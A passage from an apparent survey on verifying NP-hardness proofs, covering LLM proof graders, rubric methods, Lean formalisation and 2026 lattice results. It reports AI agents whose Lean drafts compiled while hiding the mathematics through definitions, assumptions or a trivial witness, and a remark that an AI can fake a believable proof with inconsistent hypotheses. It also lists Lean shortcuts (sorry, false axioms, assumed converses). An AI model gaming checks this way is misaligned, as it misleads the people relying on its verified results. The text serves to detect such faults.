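These patterns are a particular concern for reductions because their proofs follow such a fixed layout. In the Karp dataset experiment, o1's answers followed that layout even where the proof of the converse had a gap.

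Telling the grader to be harsher would not solve the problem. ProofGrader already took points off good proofs for omitting trivial justifications, and for a false start that the author had abandoned before giving a valid proof.

### Where models and people disagree

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of human and model graders. Five models attempted 272 problems at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight specialists spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven model graders marked them too. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

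GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1 percent of the proofs, close to the 67.7 percent that people passed, but it passed 38.0 percent of the proofs that people had failed. Those made up about one in six of all the proofs it passed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent of the proofs that people had failed.

DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the human one, 72.2 percent, partly because its errors cancelled. It passed 39.6 percent of the proofs that people failed and failed 12.3 percent of the proofs that people passed. A pass rate close to the human one is therefore poor evidence that a grader can tell a complete proof from an incomplete one.

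Score inflation was greatest in combinatorics, the branch of mathematics closest to most reductions, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the human graders' scores. In complex analysis, several models graded more harshly than the human graders, who accepted routine steps left implicit in the proofs.

A problem about the dual of a graph drawn in the plane shows how a grader can overlook a missing assumption. The dual has a vertex for each region of the drawing and, for each edge of the graph, an edge joining the regions on either side. The dual has as many regions as the original graph has vertices only if the original graph is connected. For example, a graph with two vertices and no edges leaves the plane as a single region, so its dual is a single vertex, which has one region instead of two when drawn.

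None of the five models' proofs assumed that the graph was connected, and human experts gave each of them 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of these proofs 0.9 and praised its structure. A human reader who asks where the proof uses connectedness will find that it never does, although the construction needs it. (The graders in the study by Nader and colleagues split in a similar way on connectivity problems, where people named incomplete reasoning as a joint leading failure and the model grader did not.)

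### Do models just add up true statements?

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that model graders treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". On this account, a grader gives credit for each correct statement and too little weight to whether the statements together prove the theorem. If so, a proof with a deleted step should lose only the credit for that step, even when the rest of the proof depends on it.

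One model answered a question about minimum spanning trees with an NP-hardness reduction from the known problem 3-Partition to an invented problem called "12Partition". GPT-5.2 Pro gave the answer a score of 0.25 because the proof was coherent, even though it didn't prove what the question asked for.

Other scores are harder to explain by a habit of adding up valid statements. GPT-5.2 Pro gave up to 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message, with no argument to credit. Nearly every leading grader gave 0.9 to supposed proofs of a false theorem in algebra. Some of those proofs rested on false claims about polynomials, so the graders must also have accepted invalid statements.

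In a third group of cases, the grader found the fault and then largely disregarded it. One problem asked for a function that is in the space $L^p$ (roughly, the functions whose $p$-th power has a finite integral) and in no other $L^q$. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly observed that the proposed function was in $L^q$ for every $q < p$, but it still awarded 0.5 because the proof established part of the claim. A teacher might also give partial credit, but for a published theorem, proving only part of the claim proves a different theorem. Similarly, a reduction proved only in the forward direction doesn't establish NP-hardness, even in part.

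The graders' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached their scores, because in the main experiment each model gave its score first and justified it only when a second prompt asked. Gonzalez and colleagues also examined runs in which the model could write an analysis before scoring. In these runs, the models often named serious flaws but still gave generous scores. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration between analysis and decision, which is a different explanation from the bag of statements.

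Presentation explains little of the variation in the models' scores. The density of mathematical typesetting correlated at 0.17 with Qwen 2.5 Max's scores and 0.16 with Llama 4 Maverick's, so it accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in each. It had no significant relationship with GPT-5.2 Pro's scores.

The study's results therefore seem to reflect at least two kinds of grading failure. A grader may miss a gap in the proof, as with the dual graph, or find the gap but score the proof as if the gap were minor. A better list of things to look for could help graders find more gaps, but correcting the scores requires a stricter rule for turning findings into a verdict.

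### Planting faults and deleting steps

An experimenter can separate these failures by planting a fault at a known place in a correct proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did something close to this. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added faults, such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. Each fault matched a deduction in the marking scheme. Two experts marked each of the 48 damaged proofs.

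The experts agreed with each other at 0.76, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The model graders stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and without them the best reached 0.53. These documents helped on average, but some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content. The test did not include the strongest models available by late 2026. It also mixes omissions with other faults, so its scores don't show how often a grader misses a deleted step.

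Anyone who plans to rely on a grader for reductions can measure that directly. The reduction from 3SAT to Independent Set offers three useful deletions:

- the whole converse, which any competent grader should notice;
- the sentence in the converse saying that a set never contains both a variable and its negation, which leaves a proof gap;
- the remark that variables outside the set may take either value, which leaves only an expository omission.

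The tester edits the text around each cut so that it reads smoothly, mixes the damaged copies with intact ones, and has the grader mark them all. A good grader fails the first two damaged versions, passes the intact proof, and at most asks for clarification on the third. Asking for a list of faults as well as a verdict shows whether a grader that passed a damaged proof missed the gap or noticed it and judged it acceptable.

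Testing a grader on proofs with steps deleted will probably make it look better than it is. Deleting a step leaves an obvious gap, while a model that never worked out the step may cover the gap with a phrase like "the corresponding vertex". Textbook reductions are also a poor choice for the final test, because the grader may know the complete proof from its training data. An obscure reduction with renamed gadgets is safer.

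### Searching published papers for errors

In May 2025 the SPOT benchmark tested models on published papers with known errors, and o3 found 21.1 percent of the errors. In October 2026 the benchmark project MathArena used GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the results in 656 earlier preprints and 137 later ones. Major errors were less common in the later group. Authors may have begun to run similar checks before posting, but the two groups could also differ in subject or difficulty.

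SPOT's percentage is a share of errors that people had already identified, but new papers have no complete list of errors, so nobody knows what fraction a search of them missed.

If a theorem is true, searching for counterexamples cannot expose a gap in its proof. This was the case with the o1 model's map to Induced Matching, which was correct.

No single graph or formula can refute the statement that a problem is NP-hard, so a search for counterexamples has to target a claim inside the proof, such as that the constructed graph has a biclique exactly when the original has a clique. If the proof never states that equivalence precisely, the searcher must first work out what it should have been.

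### When several graders agree

Taking the majority verdict from several runs of a grader gives less protection than it appears to. In the Open Proof Corpus test, a single run of GPT-5 was right 89.3 percent of the time, and the majority of five runs was right 90.8 percent of the time. If the runs had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 99 percent of the time. Wrong human labels explain some of the gap, but with 5 percent of labels wrong, a nearly perfect majority would still have scored about 95 percent. Most of GPT-5's mistakes evidently recurred from run to run.

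The model that wrote a proof is an even worse choice of grader. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge each other's proofs and their own, and three were least accurate on their own proofs. The o3 model judged 76.9 percent of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8 to 87.8 percent of the others' proofs. All three graders that Ma and colleagues compared this way also made their largest errors on proofs from their own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average, while o3 slightly underrated its own. The common problem is therefore lower accuracy, not necessarily favouritism.

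Different models can also miss the same error, as the false algebra theorem showed. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for graders to favour models from their own family after adjusting for the quality of the proofs. But two models from different companies may still make the same mistake, for instance because both learned a standard argument from the same textbooks and fill in a step without noticing that the proof omits it.

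Passes from several graders are stronger evidence that a proof is sound if the graders make their mistakes independently. Suppose a proof is equally likely to be sound or unsound before grading. The published rates for GPT-5.2 Pro imply that it passed about 91 percent of the proofs that people passed and 38 percent of those they failed. A pass then raises the probability that the proof is sound from 50 to about 71 percent. Two passes from independent graders with the same rates would raise it to 85 percent, and three to 93 percent. If all three always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 71 percent.

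By this measure, ChatGPT finding no fault in its seven-page proof for Conitzer under repeated questioning is little more evidence than a single pass would give. Newer graders should have better rates, but the same reasoning applies to them.

### Asking for the missing step

Researchers usually have no reference solution for a new theorem, so a grader of new work faces the conditions under which o3 did worst. For reductions, though, the seven obligations provide a marking scheme before anyone has written the proof. For each obligation, the grader should quote the passage that meets it or write "absent". It should also answer a question that names a possible omission, as in these examples.

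| Obligation | What to quote | A question that names a possible omission |
|---|---|---|
| Hard source | The definition and the citation | Does the cited result cover clauses with three different variables? |
| Direction | The sentence introducing an arbitrary instance | Which problem does that instance belong to? |
| Every instance | The rule for each kind of input | What does the map do with an isolated vertex? |
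| Time and size | The bound on the output | Does the map turn a number in the input into that many objects? |
| Forward direction | The witness the proof builds | Where does the proof show that it has the required size? |
| Converse direction | The recipe for an arbitrary witness | What does it return for a matching whose only edge is $u_a w_b$? |
| The theorem stated | The final conclusion | Which sentence shows that the constructed graph is planar? |

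With the named questions, the grader looks for a particular sentence rather than for something absent. A grader asked "Is the converse complete?" judges the whole paragraph, which may look fine. The question about $u_a w_b$ has a definite answer: the o1 proof returns the empty set. To find such cases, one can give a separate model run the definition of the target problem and the construction, and ask it to list the kinds of witness that could occur. The proof is withheld so that its assumptions cannot narrow the list.

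Dekoninck and colleagues used a related method to help their human judges. They had o4-mini summarise each proof and flag up to four possible problems from a list that included missing edge cases, skipped computations and steps called trivial. They told the model not to give a verdict and warned it that finding no issues probably meant it had not looked closely enough. This warning encourages false alarms, which are acceptable when a person checks each one. The judges reported that they worked faster and found errors more accurately, although the researchers did not measure this in a controlled comparison.

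For reductions, the items should not be added up into a score. Olympiad marking schemes award points for separate steps, which makes sense for a student's partial progress, but a reduction that meets only six of its seven obligations does not prove its theorem. A simple rule is to pass the proof only if every item has a sound supporting passage. The final decision then depends on the rule instead of the grader, which may identify a fatal gap and still pass the proof.

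QEDBENCH also tried a stricter rubric, which penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with human scores barely changed (0.67 instead of 0.69), and Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that detailed instructions have limited value, which is a possible objection to relying on rubrics. But the human experts had marked only by the original rubric, so a grader that followed the stricter one should have agreed with them less. The experiment also didn't test a list that requires a quotation for each item.

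Having a model argue for different verdicts can also help. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge which defence was fairest. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for a majority vote over 16 ordinary runs. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. A simpler version for a new reduction is to ask one model to defend the proof as complete and a different model to name the first obligation the proof fails to meet, without showing either model the other's answer.

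When two models disagree about a proof, a person has to settle the disagreement. If one model's output includes the objection that no sentence covers edges between two pairs, a reader can search the proof for such a sentence and write the missing argument if there is none. An approval without quoted passages doesn't give the reader anything that specific to check.

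## Formal verification and what it leaves unchecked

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The formal language cannot express a phrase like "the other direction is similar", so a skipped step leaves a visible gap. But the kernel checks the proof only against the theorem in the file, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Formalisation can therefore miss an omission that is hidden in an assumption, a definition or the statement itself.

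### A missing case in Lean

A short reduction from Independent Set to Vertex Cover shows how this happens. In a graph $G$ with $n$ vertices, the vertices outside an independent set touch every edge, and no edge joins two vertices outside a vertex cover. The map therefore keeps the graph and changes the threshold from $k$ to $n-k$. In simplified Lean, the author might begin like this:

```lean
theorem correct (G : Graph) (k : Nat) :
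    HasIndepSet G k ↔ HasVertexCover G (n G - k) := by
  constructor
  · intro ⟨S, hS⟩                    -- forward direction
    exact ⟨complement S, covers hS⟩
```

The command `constructor` splits the equivalence into its two directions, and the last two lines prove the forward one. In prose, a writer could stop here and announce that Vertex Cover is NP-hard. Lean reports an error and prints the goal that is still open:

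```lean
HasVertexCover G (n G - k) → HasIndepSet G k
```

Writing the converse reveals a second omission. A cover with at most $n-k$ vertices leaves at least $n-(n-k)$ vertices outside it, and the author needs that number to be at least $k$. This fails in Lean when $k > n$, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $1 - 2$ is 0. For a graph with one vertex and $k = 2$, the answer to the source instance is no, but the map produces an instance whose answer is yes, because the graph has no edges and the empty set is therefore a vertex cover of at most 0 vertices. On paper, $n-k$ would be $-1$ and the answer would correctly be no. The author cannot prove the remaining goal, `k ≤ n G`, because some instances violate it, but can repair the reduction by mapping every instance with $k > n$ to a fixed no-instance.

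Three shortcuts make the file compile without that repair. The author can write `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal and produces only a warning:

```lean
have size : k ≤ n G := sorry
```

Declaring the missing fact as an axiom also works, since Lean accepts axioms without proof:

```lean
axiom size (G : Graph) (k : Nat) : k ≤ n G
```

This axiom is false, and a false statement implies everything, so the same file could go on to prove any theorem at all. Finally, the author can assume the hard part as a hypothesis:

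```lean
theorem correct (G : Graph) (k : Nat)
    (converse : HasVertexCover G (n G - k) → HasIndepSet G k) :
    HasIndepSet G k ↔ HasVertexCover G (n G - k)
```

The proof of this theorem is correct, but the theorem states only that the equivalence holds if the converse does. Assuming `k ≤ n G` instead of the converse would give a useful result, but it wouldn't cover every instance.

### Auditing the file

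The command `#print axioms correct` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including any from imported files. The placeholder appears in this list as `sorryAx`, and the false axiom as `size`. An ordinary proof in classical mathematics depends on at most three axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Searching the file for `sorry` is a weaker test, because the gap may be in a lemma from another file.

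The command does not reveal the added hypothesis, because it is part of the statement and not an axiom. Someone has to read the statement and the lines above it. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentions declaring inconsistent variables before a theorem as a simple way for an AI system to make a proof look believable when it isn't.

Fixing the statement before the search for a proof begins is safer. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) does this for proofs about the stability and safety of control systems. Its model may write only the body of each proof, and an audit rejects `sorry` and any non-standard axiom. Other projects use a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. A program called Comparator then checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of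 68 open problems that uses Comparator because Comparator's developers designed it to withstand attempts to cheat. A challenge file stops the prover from changing the statement, but it doesn't help if the person who wrote the file got the statement wrong.

### What running time adds

Even with the repair, the theorem `correct` would not show that Vertex Cover is NP-hard, because it doesn't mention polynomial time. Lean's logic treats two functions as equal if they always return the same outputs, even if a program for one takes a second and a program for the other takes a century. Running time belongs to the program and not to the function, so a theorem about functions alone can't bound it. Without a time condition, this map is a correct reduction:

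```lean
noncomputable def f (x : Source) : Target :=
  if IsYes x then yesInstance else noInstance
```

The map sends every yes-instance of the source problem to one fixed yes-instance of the target problem, and every no-instance to one fixed no-instance. Proving that it preserves answers takes a couple of lines, whatever the source problem is, and the proof passes the axiom audit because it needs only the standard axioms. If a formal definition of NP-hardness required only a function that preserves answers, every problem with both a yes-instance and a no-instance would count as NP-hard.

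A theorem about a named map is more informative, because a reader can see that subtracting $k$ from $n$ is fast. But the certificate covers only the map's correctness, so a person has to check the running time. Janičić notes that some formal proofs of individual reductions leave out running time. The next section examines the Lean certificate for the closest vector theorem, which raises the same question of whether running time was formally verified.

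To have the computer check the running time, the author must choose a model of computation, write the map as a program in that model, prove that the program computes the map, and bound its steps. Gäher and Kunze (2021), in *Mechanising Complexity Theory*, did this in Coq for the Cook–Levin theorem. To their knowledge, it was the first result in complexity theory mechanised for a concrete model of computation. They wrote the reductions in a version of the lambda calculus, whose programs combine functions instead of moving a head along a tape. Turing machines appear only in an intermediate problem in the chain of reductions. Even so, they called the time analysis "a major overhead" compared with proving that the reductions preserve answers.

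### Errors in published lattice reductions

In *Verification of NP-hardness Reduction Functions for Exact Lattice Problems*, Kreuzer and Nipkow (2023) formalised less but still found errors. In 5,200 lines of Isabelle, they verified reductions to the closest and shortest vector problems, mainly with a vector's length defined as its largest coordinate in absolute value. Isabelle checked that the reductions preserve answers, but Kreuzer and Nipkow took the hardness of the source problems from the literature and argued in prose that the reductions run in polynomial time. Their estimate of $O(n^2)$ counts each addition as one step. Some of the numbers involve powers of 5 up to $5^{4n-1}$, so the true count is higher but still polynomial.

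The reduction to the closest vector problem comes from a textbook by Daniele Micciancio and Shafi Goldwasser. It starts from Subset Sum with numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and total $s$. Each choice of integers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gives a lattice point, whose difference from the target has the coordinates

$$\sum_i a_i x_i - s,\quad 2x_1 - 1,\ \dots,\ 2x_n - 1.$$

For ordinary Euclidean length, the allowed distance is $\sqrt n$. The last $n$ coordinates are odd, so their squares add up to at least $n$, and the first coordinate must be zero. When length means the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the allowed distance is 1, and the first coordinate can also be 1 or $-1$. For example, if the only number is 2 and the total is 1, no subset has sum 1, but $x_1 = 0$ gives the coordinates $-1$ and $-1$, so the answer to the constructed instance is yes. Kreuzer and Nipkow repaired the map by including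 the sum twice, with targets $s-1$ and $s+1$, since only $s$ is within 1 of both. When they wrote to Micciancio, he suggested multiplying the numbers and the total by a constant such as 2.

The book extends the idea to the shortest vector problem by turning the target into one more basis vector. Its argument assumes that every shortest vector uses this basis vector with coefficient $-1$. Kreuzer and Nipkow give a counterexample with the single number 3 and total 1, for which the answer is no. With 2 as the constant, the basis vectors are $(6,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and

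$$-1\cdot(6,2) + 3\cdot(2,1) = (0,1)$$

has length 1, so the map produces a yes-instance. Like the misaligned biclique, this vector is a witness the designers had not considered.

Kreuzer and Nipkow then turned to Peter van Emde Boas's 1981 proof, which goes through an intermediate problem. Given integers $b_1, \dots, b_n$ and a bound $k$, the task is to find integers $x_i$ between $-k$ and $k$, not all zero, with $\sum b_i x_i = 0$. The lattice for this problem consists of the vectors

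$$\Bigl(x_1,\ \dots,\ x_n,\ (k+1)\sum_i b_i x_i + K x_{n+1}\Bigr),$$

where $K$ must be so large that every short vector has $x_{n+1} = 0$. The printed value is $K = 2(k+1)\sum b_i + 1$, which negative numbers can make too small. For $b = (3,-2)$ and $k = 1$, it is only 5. The intermediate problem has no solution, because $3x_1 = 2x_2$ is impossible for values between $-1$ and 1 unless both are zero. But $x = (0,1,1)$ gives the lattice vector $(0,1,1)$, since $-4 + 5 = 1$. Kreuzer and Nipkow found that $K$ needs absolute values and another factor of $k$:

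$$K = 2k(k+1)\sum_i |b_i| + 1.$$

The error made this link false as a general statement, but the final theorem still holds. In Kreuzer and Nipkow's version of the preceding link, every $b_i$ is positive and $k = 1$, so the printed and corrected values of $K$ are equal. Anyone who reused the second link on its own, with negative numbers, could have gotten wrong answers.

All these counterexamples involve only one or two numbers, so a brute-force test would have found them quickly. A formal proof has the advantage of showing which inequality fails.

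### Complexity libraries in 2026

Authors essentially never formalise hardness or completeness results, according to Senellart and Gnatenko (2026) in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*. They report that 475 of 4,795 theoretical computer science preprints from 2025 announced a new result of this kind. Neither Mathlib, Lean's main library, nor CSLib, its official computer science library, defines any complexity classes. Senellart and Gnatenko found four developments that define at least one and compared them with their own.

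| Development | Proof assistant | Basis | Completeness theorems | Lines needed for Cook's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gäher and Kunze | Rocq | Lambda calculus | 3 | 19,658 |
| Balbach | Isabelle | Turing machines | 1 | 43,946 |
| poly-reductions | Isabelle | A small programming language | 0 | Not proved |
| Complexitylib | Lean | Turing machines | 3 | 29,693 |
| Senellart and Gnatenko | Lean | Logical formulas | 73 | 6,262 |

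The line counts exclude general-purpose libraries and are only a rough guide, because the developments state the theorem for different kinds of input. An earlier group wrote about 19,000 lines on verified Turing machines in Coq and concluded that the model was "inherently infeasible" for formalising complexity theory. Frank Balbach's *The Cook-Levin theorem* (2023) nevertheless uses Turing machines. It first shows that a two-tape machine whose head movements depend only on the length of the input can carry out any polynomial-time computation.

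The poly-reductions project has verified reductions for 26 problems, including all 21 of Karp's, in a tree that starts from satisfiability. But its proof that satisfiability is NP-hard depends on a lemma the project has admitted without proof, much like a `sorry`. The whole tree therefore lacks the first thing a hardness proof needs, a source problem already proved hard. Nobody doubts Cook's theorem, so the gap is only in the formalization. Senellart and Gnatenko excluded some other projects because their main theorems were admitted or empty. Some of these theorems reduced to the statement `True`, and others used complexity classes that were declared as axioms but never defined.

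Senellart and Gnatenko avoid machines by restricting the form of the map. A first-order reduction defines the new instance by fixed logical formulas about the elements of the old one. In the reduction from 3SAT to Independent Set, for example, the vertices are occurrences of literals, and the edge formula holds for two occurrences when they share a clause or one negates the other. Each new element is a tuple of $d$ old elements with one of $t$ labels, so an instance with $n$ elements gives at most $t\,n^d$ new ones. A program can evaluate any fixed first-order formula in polynomial time, so every map of this form can be computed in polynomial time. The restriction also excludes the map that looks up the answer, because no first-order formula can decide whether a 3SAT formula is satisfiable.

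This approach does not measure running time, so the library cannot express a bound such as $O(n^2)$. A user who starts with an ordinary graph or formula must first encode it as a finite structure, and the library bounds the size of that encoding but not the time needed to produce it. Developments based on machines also leave the encoding time unbounded when they write a graph as a string.

Adding a problem to the library takes a median of 869 lines, most of them written with help from Claude. A proof can take far more lines if it uses results that nobody has formalised. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, which took 1.2 million lines to formalise in Lean.

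### The theorem behind MIP* = RE

A large formalisation can contain many omissions but only one `sorry`. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, describe how this happened in their own project. MIP* = RE is a theorem about what a referee can establish by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. Part of its proof analyses a test of whether both provers are answering from the same polynomial. Lu and colleagues formalised the theorem that provers who usually pass this test must be close to answering from the same polynomial. This soundness result is the counterpart of a reduction's converse. A gap in the analysis of an earlier test had affected both the original proof of MIP* = RE and an NP-hardness result about two-player games.

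AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days, under human supervision. Some of their early drafts compiled but left out the mathematics. The paper gives an operator as a sum over the edges of a graph, then shows that it equals a matrix expression. An early draft defined the operator as that expression, so the equation held by definition. In the toy reduction, an author could do the same by defining "$G$ has a vertex cover of size $m$" to mean "$G$ has an independent set of size $n-m$". The axiom audit would not detect either problem.

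Another lemma was supposed to construct a partial quantum measurement with certain properties, but its early version assumed that a measurement with those properties existed. A third lemma was supposed to produce projections close to a given measurement, but the draft statement didn't require them to be close. The agent satisfied it with the identity on an unrelated one-dimensional space, which was useless for the next stage of the proof.

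On 29 April 2026, only the main theorem still had an explicit `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. But 114 of the 283 declarations in the project's plan were not fully formalised, because their statements, proofs or dependencies were unsettled. The number of `sorry` placeholders stayed at one for 335 commits, then rose to ten in May when the agents restored the intended statements. This increase was progress, because each new `sorry` marked a step that an assumption or a weak statement had hidden. The last placeholder was removed on 23 May.

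Lu and colleagues also wrote programs to detect such assumptions. One flags any hypothesis that repeats the theorem's conclusion, and another searches for names associated with unproved intermediate claims. When run on old versions of the project, the second found 63 suspicious declarations on 6 May and none from 11 May. These programs detect only known patterns, so the team continued to review the mathematics. One draft assumed an inequality between two matrices that is false in general, and the final proof does not use it.

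Formalisation also exposed mistakes in the published theorem. The paper required a parameter $k$ to be at least $md$, where $m$ is the number of variables and $d$ the degree, but the proof needs $k \ge 400md$. The printed condition also allowed $k = 0$ when $d = 0$, which would make the error bound zero because it contains a factor $k^2$. The theorem would then guarantee perfect agreement even from provers who sometimes fail the test. Several intermediate estimates also needed repair, but the final bound held once the conditions on $k$ were corrected.

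At the end, a coauthor of the original paper checked the main statement, and he and the team reviewed the definitions behind it. Neither check required reading all 126,367 lines. Lu and colleagues later exported the statement and the definitions it uses to a single file so that other readers can check them too.

### A valid Lean proof of a different argument

Even if the formal statement is right and the Lean proof is complete, the printed proof may still have a gap, because a model translating it into Lean may fix whatever doesn't compile. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use the example of proving that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$, which is true because the polynomial equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Their deliberately faulty proof relies on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. At $x = 0$ that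 product is $-1$, while the polynomial is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof that used the correct factorisation.

The same could happen with o1's reduction to Induced Matching. A model translating it into Lean could supply the missing choice of endpoints, and the file would compile while the printed proof still had its gap. With the biclique answer, the result would depend on the formal statement. A statement that o1's map is a correct reduction could not be proved, because $K_{3,3}$ is a counterexample, but if the statement were only that Balanced Biclique is NP-hard, the model could substitute a different map. Someone who wants Lean to check a particular reduction should therefore include the map in the statement and state each direction as a separate lemma.

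The paper's main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the prose with the Lean code and found two estimates that do not match.

In the first, the paper bounds $m$ derivatives of a solution to an auxiliary equation by $m+4$ derivatives of the given function. The corresponding Lean theorem requires $m+5$. This doesn't make the paper's estimate wrong. If the given function has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its Fourier coefficient at frequency $q$ is at most a constant times $|q|^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation adds at most one factor of $|q|$, and taking $m$ derivatives adds $m$ more, which leaves $|q|^{-3}$. The sum of these terms over a two-dimensional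 grid is finite, as the paper's argument requires. The Lean proof sums $|q|^{-4}$ instead, so it requires one more derivative.

In the other, larger mismatch, the paper and the Lean proof both bound an integral involving pressure, but they split it differently and get different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues could not easily derive either bound from the other. The paper cites a theorem about certain operators on functions, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operators.

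The theorem is still proved. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the prose proof is right. They have shown that Lean did not check these two estimates as printed. This makes no difference to someone who needs only the final theorem, but someone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another paper has to verify it separately. Under the four verdicts, the prose of those passages remains "verification incomplete" until a person reads it.

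Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Their result rules out a procedure that translates every text faithfully, but a careful reader can still compare one paper with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Experts still make mistakes when checking the statement, though it is much less work than checking the proof. Ordinary mathematical writing leaves the reader to fill in many details, such as whether a number may be zero or what kind of division is meant. In *Visored*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a wrong choice that compiles but changes the claim "silent semantic drift".

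For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 main theorem statements from the journal in Lean by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the statements and found errors in the formalisation of 11 papers, or 22 percent. In seven other papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false without it. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of $\log \ell$, which is zero when $\ell = 1$. The team fixed all of these problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

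These statements were comparatively easy. For 36 of the 50, Mathlib already had all the necessary definitions. A theorem about NP-hardness needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, so its author has more chances to make a mistake.

A larger collection, Google's Formal Conjectures, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for wrong formalisations. These figures don't give an error rate, because one statement may have needed several fixes, one fix may have covered several statements, and some errors probably remain. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 benchmark statements from this collection and had AI formalise the other 18. It warns that errors may remain and is seeking further expert review.

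Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to look for a surprisingly easy proof or disproof of each theorem, since either would suggest that the formal statement was wrong. For a hardness theorem, one easy proof to try uses a map that looks up whether each instance is a yes or a no and outputs a fixed instance with the same answer. If this proof works, the formal statement is missing the requirement that the reduction run in polynomial time.

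## The lattice hardness proofs of 2026 and how they were checked

In August 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written NP-hardness proof about lattices. The instances it constructs are far too large for any computer to store, so nobody can test the whole reduction on small examples. The evidence that the proof is correct consists of a Lean certificate, checks by human readers, and later theorems that reuse or strengthen it.

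### Lattices and approximate answers

The rank of a lattice is the number of linearly independent vectors that generate it. For example, $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$ generate a lattice of rank 2, whose points are $(2a+b,\,2b)$ for whole numbers $a$ and $b$. Its shortest nonzero vector is $(2,0)$, with length 2, and the lattice point closest to the target $(1,1)$ is $(1,2)$, at distance 1.

An algorithm that approximates the closest vector within a factor $\gamma$ may return any lattice point at most $\gamma$ times as far from the target as the nearest one. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the points $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are also acceptable, since both lie at distance $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. A larger factor makes the problem easier, so proving hardness for a larger factor is a stronger result.

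Hardness proofs use a yes-or-no version of the problem, in which the instance includes a distance $r$ and a promise that the target is either within $r$ of the lattice or farther than $\gamma r$ from it. An approximation algorithm can tell these cases apart by comparing the distance of its answer with $\gamma r$. The reduction must therefore send satisfiable formulas to targets within $r$ (completeness) and unsatisfiable ones to targets beyond $\gamma r$ (soundness).

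### The theorem in chapter 7

The proof is chapter 7 of the manuscript behind OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, dated 1 August 2026. The theorem states that approximating the closest vector within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ is NP-hard for Euclidean distance. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, $n$ is the rank of the lattice and the proof is a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT. The same construction gives a hardness factor of $n^{1/200}$ for the nearest codeword problem, which asks which string in a binary code differs from a given string in the fewest positions.

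Earlier proofs had shown hardness for every constant factor, and then for $n^{a/\log\log n}$ with a constant $a$, where the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. In the podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026), the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert says this record had stood for more than 20 years. OpenAI's factor of $n^{1/400}$ has a fixed exponent, but it is tiny in practice, reaching 2 only when $n$ has 121 digits.

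OpenAI describes the problem as "related to post-quantum cryptography". Peikert points out that cryptography does not use the closest vector problem at these factors. Schemes based on other lattice problems rely on factors such as $n$ or $n^{1.5}$, so the theorem does not prove any of them secure.

### From a formula to a table

The reduction turns a 3SAT formula into linear equations modulo 2, then into a nearest codeword problem, and finally into a closest vector problem. Most of the work is in constructing the equations. Hair and Sahai give the clearest overview of that construction, and Zhao Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026) summarises OpenAI's original parameters.

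The construction encodes an assignment as a polynomial over a finite field, a number system with $q$ elements that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each variable gets its own field element, called its anchor. Exactly one polynomial of degree less than the number of variables equals 1 at the anchors of the true variables and 0 at the anchors of the false ones.

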